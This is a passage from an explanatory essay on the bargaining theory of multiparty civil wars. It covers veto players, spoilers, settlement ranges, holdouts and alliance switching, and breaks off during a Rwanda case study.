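# Veto players and spoilers in multiparty civil wars, and whether AI agents would repeat the pattern

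## What veto players and spoilers are

A civil war is a war between a government and one or more organised non-state armed groups inside the same country. Many civil wars have more than two sides, and each extra party brings its own leaders, fighters and idea of a tolerable peace. Political scientists who study how such wars end have two terms for parties that obstruct peace. A veto player is a party with its own aims and enough strength to keep the war going until it gets terms it can accept. A spoiler is a leader or party that uses violence to undermine a peace process it sees as a threat.

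Both terms fit into a theory of war as failed bargaining. The theory concerns parties with aims, strength and information to hide, and its reasoning is the same whether or not those parties are guerrilla armies. This raises the question of whether many AI agents with different goals would have the same trouble making and keeping agreements. AI agents here are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

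### War as a bargain that fails

Suppose two equally strong sides are fighting over something they could divide, such as territory or seats in a government, with a total value of 1. If they fight to the finish, each has an even chance of taking everything, so each expects 0.5. Each side also loses the equivalent of 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Any split that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than war, since the other side gets the rest. The set of agreements that every party with a veto prefers to continued war is the settlement range, which the literature often calls the bargaining range.

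The general form comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If side A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then both prefer peace at any share *x* for A that satisfies

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of the range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, which is 0.2 in the example. Relative strength moves the range but does not close it. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, which is worse for B, but B would still prefer a deal in that range to fighting. War is therefore a puzzle, because two sides that both know they will lose something by fighting should be able to find a deal.

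Fearon's result needs three assumptions. The sides must accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And they must be able to divide the stakes finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. The third assumption looks the most doubtful, since two princes cannot both have the same throne. Fearon replies that parties can usually add money, link one issue to another, or take turns, and he cites Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Probably nobody proposed alternating kings when France and Prussia fell out over the Spanish succession, but he attributes that to convention and domestic politics more than to the nature of thrones. He accepts indivisible stakes as a logically possible explanation for war but finds it less convincing than his two main ones,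 private information and commitment problems.

Private information is what a party knows about its own strength or resolve that others do not. Suppose each side in the example estimates its chance of winning at 0.7, based on what it alone knows about its troops and plans. Each then values war at 0.6, and no division of 1 gives 0.6 to both. If both estimates are only 0.55, the range of acceptable splits shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. A deal is still possible as long as the two estimates together exceed 1 by less than the combined costs of fighting.

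Fearon argues that a side gets better terms by looking strong, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength. This makes its claims less credible, so the sides can't easily solve the problem by sharing what they know. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes the resulting choice as a trade-off between risk and return, because a bigger offer is more likely to secure peace but leaves less for the side making it.

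Suppose A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to B, which may be resolute, with war costs of 0.1, or weary, with war costs of 0.3. A resolute B needs 0.4 to stop fighting, while a weary B needs only 0.2. If A offers 0.4, it gets peace for certain and keeps 0.6. If A offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weary and gets a war worth 0.4 to A when B is resolute. Once A thinks B is more likely weary than resolute, the lower offer has the higher expected value, so A makes it and sometimes ends up in a war that it would have avoided with better information. B cannot prevent this by announcing that it is resolute, because a weary B would announce the same thing.

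A commitment problem is a party's inability to make others believe it will keep a deal once doing so is no longer in its interest. It can cause a war even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a government and a rebel group, again equally strong, agree on an even split, on condition that the rebels disarm. If the government would then win a renewed war with probability 0.9, war would be worth 0.8 to it, more than the 0.5 it agreed to. The rebels can foresee this. They can count on at most 0.2 after disarming, against 0.4 from fighting now, so they fight on. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save. Here disarmament raises the government's value for war by 0.4, and the surplus is only 0.2.

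Fearon wrote about states, but Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argued that the commitment problem is much worse inside a country. Armies can withdraw behind a border and defend it after a war between states, but the parties to a civil war have to form one state with one army, so at some point one of them has to give up its weapons with no court or neutral police to protect it. In her view, the enemies could often agree on terms but could not trust each other to keep them. Of the 41 civil wars she studied between 1940 and 1990, 17 had formal peace negotiations, and almost all of those talks got as far as drafting a ceasefire. Yet only 20 per cent of civil wars in the period ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states.

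Powell also leans towards commitment problems, for a different reason. He cites Fearon's later finding that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more. After a few years of fighting, the enemies have a fairly accurate picture of each other, so little private information should remain. Powell acknowledges that this is a research bet rather than a proven result, and he suggests that private information may matter more at the start of a war and commitment problems more in prolonged wars. That division seems sensible for two parties, but it is less obviously right where new armed groups keep appearing, because nobody has had years to learn about the newest ones.

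### Veto players

The example so far has two bargainers and treats each as a single decision-maker. Fearon acknowledged this simplification, remarking that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, though clumsy, name for his subject. The concept of a veto player helps identify how many bargainers a war actually has.

The term "veto player" comes from the study of legislatures. In his 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems*, George Tsebelis defined veto players as the individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change, and counted both institutions and political parties among them. His later book *Veto Players* argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart.

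The political scientist David Cunningham applied the idea to civil wars in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006). He defines veto players as the actors who must approve a settlement, and he found that wars with more of them last longer. An armed group has a veto only for as long as it can fight, while a legislator's veto comes from a constitution. Vetoing a settlement also means that the war continues, rather than that an existing law stays in place, as it would in a parliament.

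In Cunningham's book *Barriers to Peace in Civil War* (2011), the chapter *A veto player theory of conflict bargaining* says that only some combatants count as veto players, namely those strong enough to prolong a war deliberately to get a better deal. The next chapter, *Testing the effect of veto players on duration*, gives three properties that a party needs to qualify.

- **Separate preferences.** The party wants an outcome that differs from what the others want. Two rebel groups that would accept exactly the same set of agreements are one veto player, however much their leaders dislike each other, because any deal that satisfies one satisfies both.
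- **Internal cohesion.** The party can decide as one body and make the decision stick. If a leader signs and half of the commanders carry on fighting, the signature did not deliver what it promised, and the commanders may be the ones with the veto.
- **The ability to go on fighting alone.** The party could continue the war even if every other party stopped.

Syria's civil war shows why cohesion is on the list. According to a University of Oxford politics blog from the war's early years, the government faced multiple rebel groups that often fought one another, and their coalitions were unstable and had trouble controlling their members. Neither the number of coalitions that sent delegates to talks nor the number of named rebel groups would have been a reliable count of the veto players.

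The ability to fight on alone is the hardest property to establish because it usually has not been tested. An observer has to judge whether a group would survive if everyone else made peace and the government turned its whole army on it. Knowt's *Study Notes on Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, a summary of the 2006 article, lists troop numbers, terrain, access to resources and support from abroad among the relevant factors. All of these can change during a war, so a group can gain or lose a veto without changing its aims. A researcher who inferred a group's capacity from the fact that it kept fighting would be assuming the link between veto players and long wars that the research was meant to test.

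A veto player can come from outside the country at war. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) distinguishes outside states that join a civil war with their own agenda from those that intervene without one. Like a rebel group, a state with its own agenda can block an end to the war because it has aims that a deal between the local parties may not meet and the means to keep the fighting going.

### Spoilers

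Spoilers are defined by what they do. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, uses the term for leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. By this definition, spoilers exist only once a peace process has begun, meaning that at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement.

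Stedman's spoilers can be inside an agreement or outside it. In Angola the rebel movement UNITA signed the Bicesse Accords in 1991, lost the election that followed and went back to war in 1992; about 300,000 people died. In Rwanda a hardline party, the CDR, stayed outside the Arusha Accords and took part in genocide to stop anyone from carrying them out. More than 800,000 people died in under three months. (Stedman also sorts spoilers by how much they want, into limited, greedy and total.)

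UNITA was both a veto player and a spoiler. It had its own aims and enough of an army left to restart a civil war. But a group can be either one without being the other. A strong armed group that fights on for years while nobody is negotiating is a veto player but not a spoiler, because there is no peace process to spoil. It is also not a spoiler if it signs a deal and keeps to it, though its strength may be the reason the deal was generous.

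A spoiler can be far too weak to have a veto. Stedman lists the favourite methods of spoilers outside an agreement: assassinating moderates, staging massacres whenever talks make progress, and finding allies in the army and police who will sabotage the deal. A group can use any of these methods without being able to hold out alone against a government for years, and a few dozen people are enough to carry out an assassination.

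A small attack can do so much damage because of the commitment problem. In Walter's account, parties that are about to disarm become hypersensitive to even the smallest treaty violation, because they will soon be unable to defend themselves if the other side is cheating. A bomb from a third-party spoiler can look like cheating, or like proof that the other side cannot control its own people. That fear can send the signatories back to war, and their own armies then keep the war going.

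The distinction affects who needs to take part in peace negotiations. A veto player left without acceptable terms can continue the war by itself, so there is no full peace until it agrees or loses the capacity to fight. If a spoiler is weak, negotiators at least have the option of going ahead without its consent and protecting the agreement.

### How common wars with more than two parties are

According to the Oxford blog post, which uses a dataset from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), about 20 per cent of the civil wars active in a given year from 1946 to 1999 had more than two combatants. From 2000 to the early 2010s, the share was about 30 per cent. Between 1992 and 2013, the number of active civil wars fell from 50 to 33, while the number with more than two combatants rose from 10 to 12.

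Wars with more than two parties are a large minority whether we count years of conflict or whole conflicts. According to the Knowt notes on Cunningham's 2006 article, 90 of 288 internal armed conflicts, or 31 per cent, had more than two parties. This figure is second-hand and may not be directly comparable with the count by years, because the 90 could include conflicts that had a third party for only part of their duration, and the notes list outside states among the possible participants.

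The overall number of conflicts has since risen steeply. Uppsala University's UCDP (2026), the conflict data programme behind most of these counts, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since its data begin in 1946. Thirteen were wars, which UCDP defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* reports that eight of the 65 were between states and the other 57 were between a government and rebels within a country.

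Those 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries. In *Conflict Trends*, a PRIO report on the same data, Rustad (2026) found that just 16 of the 35 had a single conflict. Myanmar had five civil conflicts at once, and Israel had two civil and three international ones. The gap between the numbers of conflicts and countries has widened over the past decade, which Rustad takes as a sign that more actors are involved. That is probably right, but several conflicts in one country are not the same as several parties in one war. Two insurgencies in different regions, with different demands, might each be able to settle separately with the government. Their settlements depend on each other when the terms one group gets affect what the other will accept, or when the government can spare troops for one front only by making peace on the other.

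None of these figures is a count of veto players. The share of civil wars with three or more veto players could be somewhat below a third, because some of the extra combatants would be too weak to fight on alone. It could also be somewhat above a third, because in some wars with only two combatants an outside state with its own agenda may hold a third veto.

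## How each added party changes the set of acceptable settlements

The simplest reason extra veto players might prolong a war is that fewer agreements will satisfy all of them. If the other parties' demands stay the same, a new veto player can shrink the set of acceptable agreements, by a little or a lot, or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. The other parties' demands may change, however, because each party judges a settlement against the war it would otherwise fight, and a new party changes that war.

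### Dividing a prize among more parties

When two equally strong sides divide a prize worth 1 and war would waste 0.2 of it, their settlement range covers 20 per cent of the possible divisions. An illustrative calculation, not taken from any published model, extends this to more parties. Suppose *n* parties divide the prize, their only alternative is a war among all of them that wastes a share *S*, and they agree about each other's chances of winning. The amounts they expect from war then add up to 1 − *S*, so a settlement can give every party what it expects from fighting and leave *S* to share out.

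With three parties, each possible division corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each give one party everything. Each party's minimum cuts a strip off the side opposite its own corner. What remains is a smaller triangle of the same shape, with sides *S* times as long, so it has *S*² of the area. With four parties the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the acceptable part is *S*³ of its volume. For *n* parties, the acceptable divisions make up

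*S*<sup>*n*−1</sup>

of all divisions. The relative strength of the parties does not affect this share, only where the acceptable part lies.

| Number of parties | Acceptable share if war always wastes 0.2 | Acceptable share if war wastes 0.1 per party |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 4% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 7.8% |

The fall from 20 per cent to 4 and then 0.8 depends on the waste staying fixed as parties join, but another army will usually add to the destruction. If each party adds 0.1 to the waste, the share of acceptable settlements falls much more slowly, and it rises again with the sixth party because war has become so wasteful that everyone will settle for very little.

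The share of acceptable divisions never reaches zero in either column. A mediator who knew every party's minimum could give each party that much and divide the remainder, however few divisions were acceptable. The share matters more when nobody knows the minimums and proposals are partly guesswork. An equal split of a remainder of 0.2 leaves two parties 0.1 each above their minimums but four parties only 0.05 each, so with more parties a smaller misjudgement is enough to leave one of them worse off than in a war.

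### A new party between two others

When parties are dividing a prize, each new party wants a share that another could have had. But many civil wars are also about questions that need one answer for the whole country, such as how much power the regions should have or whether the law should be religious. If the possible answers can be ordered from one extreme to the other, a new party's position may fall between those of two others, and then needing its consent may not make a settlement harder to reach.

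*Decision Making in Political Systems*, the article in which Tsebelis defined veto players, states that adding a player whose consent is necessary never enlarges the set of changes that everyone prefers to the status quo. Moving two such players further apart along a line never enlarges it either. The set can stay the same, however, when a player is added. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, explains that a veto player located between two others is "absorbed" by them, meaning that its veto has no effect on the possible outcomes.

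Suppose current policy is at 0 and two veto players want 0.4 and 1. The first would accept anything up to 0.8, which is as far from 0.4 as 0 is, and the second would accept all of that too. A third veto player at 0.7 would accept anything up to 1.4, so adding it changes nothing. A third at 0.2 would accept nothing beyond 0.4, which would cut the set of acceptable settlements in half. Tsebelis gives the example of the French presidency. A president from the parliamentary majority adds no obstacle to the majority's plans, but President Mitterrand, who faced a right-wing majority, refused to sign its ordinances and forced it to pass the same measures as ordinary laws.

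This reasoning assumes that the alternative to agreement is the same no matter how many players there are. That is reasonable for a legislature, which keeps the existing law if it can't agree on a new one. But when armed parties can't agree, the alternative is war, and its likely result depends on who is fighting.

### A three-party dispute

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) presents a model in which the alternative to agreement depends on who fights. The paper is about states and the outbreak of war, but the parties could equally be armed groups deciding whether to go on fighting. In the model, all parties know each other's aims, strength and costs, and any agreement they reach will hold, so private information and commitment problems cannot explain a war.

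Three parties disagree about a policy, which is a position on a line. Each has an ideal point *s*, a strength *k* and a cost of war *c*. Its payoff is 1, minus the distance between its ideal point and the final policy, minus *c* if it fights. A party's chance of winning a war is its share of the combined strength of everyone fighting, and the winner sets the policy at its ideal point. In a three-way war, each party fights for itself.

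Gallop's game starts with a proposal set by a rule, because if one of the parties made it, the results might depend on which one. The rule picks the median of the proposals that would lead to peace, or the middle party's ideal point if there are none. He compares this to an unbiased mediator whose only interest is avoiding war. All three parties then decide simultaneously whether to accept the proposal or attack another party. If only two of them fight, the third chooses whether to join. A party that stays out avoids the losses of war but has to live with the winner's policy.

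With only two equally strong parties, suppose A wants a policy of 0 and B wants a policy of 1. Fighting harms each party as much as moving the policy 0.05 further from the one it wants. A war would put the policy at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each party expects an average distance of 0.50 from the policy it wants. With the harm from fighting added, war is as bad for A as a policy of 0.55 and as bad for B as a policy of 0.45. They can settle on any policy between 0.45 and 0.55.

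Adding a third party, M, at 0.5, with the same strength and cost of fighting, eliminates the settlement range, even though M is a moderate and A and B want what they wanted before. This assumes for now that nobody joins a war between two others. M would accept any policy from 0.20 to 0.80, which includes everything A and B could have agreed on. But A can now attack M instead of B. That war would leave the policy at 0 or 0.5, an average distance of only 0.25 from A's ideal point. With the cost of fighting, it is as bad for A as a policy of 0.30, so A accepts nothing above 0.30. By the same arithmetic, B accepts nothing below 0.70, so no policy is acceptable to both.

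In general, with A's ideal point at 0 and nobody joining in, A accepts a policy *x* between 0 and *s*<sub>B</sub> only if

*x* ≤ min( *s*<sub>M</sub>*k*<sub>M</sub> / (*k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>M</sub>), *s*<sub>B</sub>*k*<sub>B</sub> / (*k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>) ) + *c*<sub>A</sub>.

The two terms in the brackets are the average distances A can expect from attacking M and from attacking B. Each extra party gives A another option, which can lower the maximum distance A will accept but can't raise it. Gallop points out that a peaceful proposal must satisfy two such conditions when there are two parties and six when there are three.

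The assumption that nobody else joins the fight is strong, and it is wrong in this example. If A and M fight while B stays out, the policy ends up at 0 or 0.5, an average distance of 0.75 from what B wants. If B joins, it has a one-in-three chance of setting the policy itself. Its average distance falls to 0.50, or 0.55 after including losses from fighting, so B does better by joining.

A can foresee that attacking M would start a three-way war, from which A also expects a distance of 0.50 plus a cost of 0.05. A now prefers a policy of 0.5 to fighting, and by symmetry so does B. Attacking each other directly would be no better, because M would join that war. The settlement range is again 0.45 to 0.55, as it was before M arrived.

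Gallop describes this kind of peace as successful deterrence and gives the Taiwan Strait as an example. In his reading, no policy that Taiwan and the United States would accept is better for China than a war against Taiwan alone. Peace lasts because China does not expect that it could fight Taiwan without also fighting the United States.

### When no settlement is left

Deterrence always works in the symmetrical example. A bystander joins whenever war costs it less than 0.25, and if war costs 0.25 or more, A and B will accept a policy of 0.5 anyway. Gallop's model produces war only when the parties differ more from one another.

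In one of his cases, A's ideal policy is 0, M's is 0.1 and B's is 1. M is three times as strong as either of the others, but war lowers M's payoff by 0.5, compared with 0.1 for each of them. If A attacks M, B joins, and the three-way war is as bad for A as a policy of 0.36, so A accepts nothing higher. B does better by attacking A, because M would lose too much by joining that war. B then has an even chance of winning and accepts nothing below 0.40. No policy is acceptable to both A and B, so war follows. Without M, they could have settled anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

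A and B are comparing peace with different wars. A expects a three-way war, which would put the policy at 0.26 on average, while B expects a war between only A and B, which would put it at 0.50. The averages differ by 0.24, and the combined costs of A and B are only 0.20, too little to cover the difference. If all the parties expected the same war, they could agree on its average result. None of them would do worse on policy than they expected to do by fighting, and they would avoid the costs. The settlement range in the divisible-prize calculation could shrink but never vanish because that calculation allowed for only one war.

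Gallop ran the model for 6,888,000 combinations of ideal points, strengths and costs, and 75,051 of them (1.1 per cent) ended in war. This suggests that the settlement range disappears only in fairly particular circumstances, although the percentage depends on the combinations he chose and does not estimate how often real disputes have no peaceful solution. War became more common, though not steadily, as the ideal points spread out, and it sometimes occurred even when they were close together. It became less common as strengths became more unequal.

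Gallop's model assumes that each party fights for itself, though parties with similar aims might be expected to fight as allies. He argues that such parties are already allies in effect, because each is nearly satisfied if the other wins. When he gives formal allies a bonus in battle, wars become rarer and tend to have more participants, but war remains possible unless the bonus is very large.

Private information normally makes war more likely, but in the model it can also allow peace. When no settlement would satisfy fully informed parties, peace may be possible only if one of them makes a mistake. For example, a party might hold back because it overestimates the strength of the moderates.

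Gallop reports that about 15 per cent of militarised interstate disputes with more than two participants escalated to war, compared with 2 per cent of those with only two. The figure for exactly three participants was about 10 per cent. The difference is in the direction his model predicts, but it is weak support for the model because other states have more reason to get involved in a dispute that is heading for war anyway.

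There is also reason to expect that the settlement range among veto players in a civil war would more often shrink than disappear. In Gallop's model, a party that stays out of a war must accept whatever policy the winner chooses. But Cunningham counts a party as a veto player only if it can keep the war going by itself, so a government and one rebel group can't settle the constitution by fighting each other while a second rebel group can still continue the war alone. A strong party might still benefit from waiting while the others wear each other down, which a model with a single round of fighting leaves out. But the easy two-party victory that makes A so demanding in the example would rarely be available.

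### Divisible prizes with more than one possible war

Gallop finds that war never happens in a three-party version of his model where the parties are dividing a good that each can keep for itself. An example shows why dividing a good might differ from a policy dispute. Suppose three equally strong parties want a prize worth 1, the winner of any war takes all of it, and fighting lowers each participant's payoff by 0.05. If bystanders stayed out, each party could expect 0.45 from attacking one of the others, and no division of the prize gives all three 0.45.

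But a bystander would get nothing by staying out and could expect about 0.28 by joining, so any war becomes a three-way war. The three parties' expectations add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to share. If war losses were large enough to keep a bystander out, a two-party attack would not be very attractive either. A moderate in a policy dispute can find it tolerable to stay out because it does not much mind who wins, but a party competing for a share of a prize cannot.

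Gallop acknowledges that his model can't represent a case like Prussia, Austria and Russia dividing up Poland, and says it won't be useful to anyone who believes that most important disputes are of that kind. Krainin also found, in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, that war is always avoidable in a three-player model with full information and no change over time. In that model, the threat of war affects who allies with whom and what share each ally can demand.

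Yet Ray (2009), in *Remarks on the Initiation of Costly Conflict*, reaches the opposite conclusion about divisible goods. His model also has full information, and society can commit to any transfers of money. But people can form groups along many lines, such as class, religion or region, and any of these groups might start a conflict with the rest of society. For each conflict taken alone, some division of the resources would leave both sides better off than fighting, but there may be no single division that prevents all of the conflicts.

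In Ray's model, small groups make a settlement harder to reach. If a small group wins, each member gets a large share of the prize, so its members put in more effort than their opponents do. In the simplest version, the cost of each extra unit of effort rises steadily and fighting destroys none of the prize. A group with a tenth of the population then has a one-in-four chance of beating everyone else, and after subtracting the cost of its effort, it expects to gain about 15.6 per cent of the prize. If the whole society consists of ten such groups, keeping them all from fighting would take about 156 per cent of the prize.

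For public goods, which everyone in the winning group enjoys in full, Ray finds that a peaceful arrangement always exists, provided that the people outside any group could also form a single group. Small groups have no advantage here because a member's benefit from winning doesn't depend on how many people share it. So the risk of conflict in Ray's model comes from divisible goods, which are safe in Gallop's model.

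These results probably conflict more because of who is assumed to fight whom than because of the goods themselves. Each of Ray's ten groups expects to fight the rest of society as a single opponent. These ten wars could not all take place together, but peace requires that no group prefer its own war to the settlement. In the three-party example with a divisible prize, everyone expects the same war. Ray recognises that the rest of society might split up once fighting began, and he conjectures that allowing for this would not fundamentally change his results. He does not prove this conjecture, and it is important because Gallop's results change a great deal once the third party can respond.

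Ray's version would fit a country where many small armed groups could each challenge the government over money or land without drawing in the others. If one group's challenge reliably started a general war, the groups would have more reason to accept a common settlement.

### The number of parties and the distance between them

When a dispute is about policy, there is a good case for looking at the distance between the parties' preferences rather than the number of veto players. As long as the alternative to agreement stays the same, adding veto players between the two extremes would not change the range of acceptable settlements. Gallop's simulations also support the focus on distance, since war became more common as the parties' aims spread out.

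Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. In Gallop's case with M at 0.1, adding M removes every possible settlement even though the extremes stay at 0 and 1. The objection also has less force when the parties want to divide something. Five armed groups that all want the same oil revenue may have identical tastes, but that doesn't make them easier to satisfy.

Number and distance are also hard to separate in practice, because a larger set of parties is more likely to include an extreme one. If parties' ideal points were scattered at random along a line of length 1, the average distance between the two furthest apart would be one third with two parties, one half with three and three fifths with four. Even if only distance mattered, the number of parties could therefore seem to matter because it partly measures distance.

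Besides the number of veto players, Cunningham separately considers their aims and strength. He predicts that wars last longer when they include veto players with more extreme aims, and also when they include stronger ones. *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* reports "some support" for both predictions, whereas wars with more veto players were substantially longer. This difference may be partly due to measurement, since counting armed groups is easier than judging how extreme their aims are. The prediction about strength may also be too simple. In Gallop's model, strengthening a moderate party has very different consequences from strengthening an extreme one, so a measure that combines the two could hide an effect of either.

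## Why talks among many armed groups take longer

A settlement that every veto player prefers to war can go unsigned for years. The parties first have to learn roughly what the others would accept, and then one has to sign while others hold out. Cunningham argues that additional veto players make both steps harder because the parties know less about one another, each has a reason to sign late, and alliances keep shifting during the talks.

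### Learning from battles

Two parties have one balance of strength to judge, while four have 6 and six have 15, by the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2. These judgments are largely separate, because strength in a civil war depends a good deal on the opponent and the place. A rebel group may be almost impossible to drive out of its own hills and useless anywhere else, and a militia that always loses to the army may easily beat the rebels in the next valley. The army's record against one group is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against another, and a group that knows how it compares with each rival cannot easily work out how the rivals compare with one another.

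The terms a party can demand also depend on who would fight beside it. If everyone takes part, two parties can split into opposing camps in only one way, four in 7 ways, and six in 31. Two or three of these line-ups might form during a war, so the parties have to guess how fighting would go in the rest.

Fighting normally helps enemies agree on how strong they are, because a side that keeps losing has to lower its expectations. Suppose a rebel group thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak compared with the army. A strong group would win 70 per cent of its battles and a weak one 30 per cent. One victory raises the group's estimate that it is strong from 50 to 70 per cent, and three in a row raise it above 90. When a war has several sides, each battle is weaker evidence, so the group's estimate would change less after each one.

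With a second rebel group at the other end of the country, the first group learns about its own strength more slowly. Suppose the army's best units are away fighting the second group for half of the battles, and the first group wins 70 per cent of those battles even if it is weak. Because it can't see where those units are, one victory now raises its estimate of the chance that it is strong to only 58 per cent, and it needs seven in a row to get above 90. The numbers are invented, but learning is slower in general because a win may be due to the group's strength or to the army fighting someone else.

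Defeats are also harder to interpret, since a party with two enemies may lose to one while saving its troops for the other. Meanwhile, the parties keep making demands based on different ideas of who would win.

### The advantage of signing last

A party holds out when it delays signing to get better terms than the early signers. If three or more parties need to agree, the early signers may have settled their own shares and started to count on peace, so the last party can ask for a large part of what they would gain from its signature. If only two need to agree, neither can wait for the other to commit and then demand more, because there is no deal until both have signed.

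Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1, the last group to sign can claim a remaining gain of 0.15, and that group loses 0.01 for each month of war. A group sure of signing last would accept up to fifteen months of extra war to do so. If it had only a one-in-three chance of signing last, its expected gain would be 0.05, and it would wait up to five months. More generally, a chance *p* of claiming a gain *G* justifies a delay of up to *pG*/*c* months, where *c* is the group's monthly loss from war.

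If three groups each wait five months, they lose a combined 0.15, which equals the entire gain they were competing for. The delay also harms the government and everyone living near the fighting.

The wait can be longer when two groups remain and each wants the other to sign first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Neither group can plan to sign on a date the other could guess, because the other would wait one day more. In the symmetrical solution, each group signs each month with a probability that leaves its rival indifferent between signing and waiting. Waiting a month loses a group 0.01 and gains it 0.15 if its rival signs, so that probability is one in fifteen. On average it takes about seven and a half months for either to sign, with a one-in-five chance of more than a year, even though each group acts sensibly throughout given its own interests.

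The incentive to delay depends on the others needing the last signature. If they can carry out the agreement among themselves, sharing out ministries and merging their armies, the last signer can no longer withhold much of the gain. If it could claim only 0.03, even certainty of signing last would justify only three months of delay. But a veto player will usually keep some bargaining power, since it can go on fighting alone and the others would still concede something to stop that.

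Negotiators could also promise early signers any improvement that a later one obtains. With two early signers, the government would then have to give up 0.15 in total to offer the last group an extra 0.05. It would have a good reason to refuse, and a group that expected refusal would have little reason to wait. But some late signers can't accept the original terms, and the promise would also make the government give up more to satisfy them.

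### Why groups change sides

If six armed groups formed two stable blocs, a mediator could treat the war as a dispute between two parties. One obstacle to forming such blocs is that allies on one question may be opponents on another. Two groups could both want to rebuild the army from scratch but disagree completely about land, so a bloc that negotiates well on the first subject would split over the second.

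Alliances between armed groups are also unstable. Christia argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* that each group wants to belong to a coalition just large enough to win, because every extra partner will want a share of power afterwards. But winning is dangerous for a weak member of the coalition. Allies face the same commitment problem as enemies, since nobody can enforce the promised division of power, and the strongest ally may purge the others once the common enemy is gone. A weaker ally will therefore often change sides and prolong the war rather than win it as a junior partner.

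An armed group may change sides when relative strength shifts, even if its own aims stay the same. Suppose A has a strength of 45, B has 30 and C has 25. Any coalition with more than half of the total strength wins, and the winners divide power in proportion to their strength. C would get 36 per cent of the power by winning with A and 45 per cent by winning with B. B also does better with C than with A, so B and C join forces. B then wins some battles, which raises its strength to 45 and reduces A's to 30. C would now get 36 per cent by winning with B and 45 per cent by winning with A, so it changes sides.

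If the strengths had been 70, 20 and 10, no alliance against A could have won, so no group would have gained by switching sides. Christia therefore expects alliances to change more often where the groups are roughly equal, as in Lebanon, than where a strong government dominates, as in Guatemala.

Her main cases include Afghanistan between 1992, when the Soviet-backed government fell, and 1998, when the Taliban held almost 90 per cent of the country. The Uzbek general Abdul Rashid Dostum first allied with the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud and then turned against him. Abdul Ali Mazari, who led the Hazaras, fought against the Pashtun leader Gulbuddin Hekmatyar and later alongside him. No group could dominate the others, and by the time the Taliban reached Kabul, their forces included many men who had previously fought for other groups.

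Armed groups had reason to fear a stronger ally. In May 1997 another Uzbek commander, Abdul Malik Pahlawan, defected to the Taliban and helped them take the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Within days the Taliban began to disarm local fighters, and Malik's men joined a revolt against them.

In the 53 multiparty civil wars on which Christia tested her theory, alliances changed about once every three years on average, and 46 per cent of the original parties went through an internal split or takeover. Talks that last a few months could easily finish before either happens, but at least one would probably happen during a decade of talks. *The Grass Is Always Greener*, a study of groups that switch between fighting for a government and against it, predicts that a group is more likely to switch where the state is weak and as more groups join its side.

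Christia thinks leaders choose allies for reasons of power, then justify the choice by pointing to a shared religion, language or history. In a set of reviews of her book, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues 2013), Zachariah Mampilly objects that ordinary fighters are less flexible. He was in eastern Sri Lanka when the commander known as Karuna broke with the Tamil Tigers and sided with the government. Many eastern Tamils stayed loyal to the Tigers, and large numbers of Karuna's fighters deserted him. Mampilly describes similar desertions in South Sudan. If leaders lose part of their army when they change sides, some switches that would otherwise benefit them will never happen.

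What makes talks harder does not always make wars longer. Costantino Pischedda, another of the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, points out that the split in the Tamil Tigers in 2004 helped the Sri Lankan army defeat them completely in 2009. In Iraq's Anbar province, local rebels turned against al-Qaeda and the violence fell sharply. A change of sides can end a war by giving one party the strength to win it. For negotiators, though, shifting alliances are mostly a problem, because the terms a bloc would accept depend on an alliance that may soon break up. They also complicate how strong a group wants to appear, since it has reason to look strong to its enemies, as Fearon argued, but its own allies may leave if it looks too strong.

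### Rwanda: two armies and a quick agreement

A statistical finding that wars with more veto players last longer does not establish that holding out or shifting alliances are the cause. Cunningham (2011), in *Bargaining and fighting in Rwanda and Burundi*, therefore traced the negotiations in Rwanda's war of 1990 to 1994, which had two combatants, and Burundi's war of 1991 to 2008, which had several. The neighbours are a useful comparison because both had been under Belgian rule, both have a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority, and both wars led to talks in Arusha, Tanzania.

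In Rwanda the government was mostly Hutu, and the rebels, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), were mostly Tutsi exiles who invaded from Uganda in October 1990. The two sides signed a ceasefire in March 1991, which failed, and a more durable one in July 1992, when talks opened in Arusha. By January 1993 they had agreed on the outline of a shared government but had not settled the hardest subject, the army. In February the RPF launched an offensive that brought it close to the capital, Kigali. The final agreement of August 1993 gave the RPF 40 per cent of the soldiers and half of the officers in a merged force, and five of the 21 cabinet seats.

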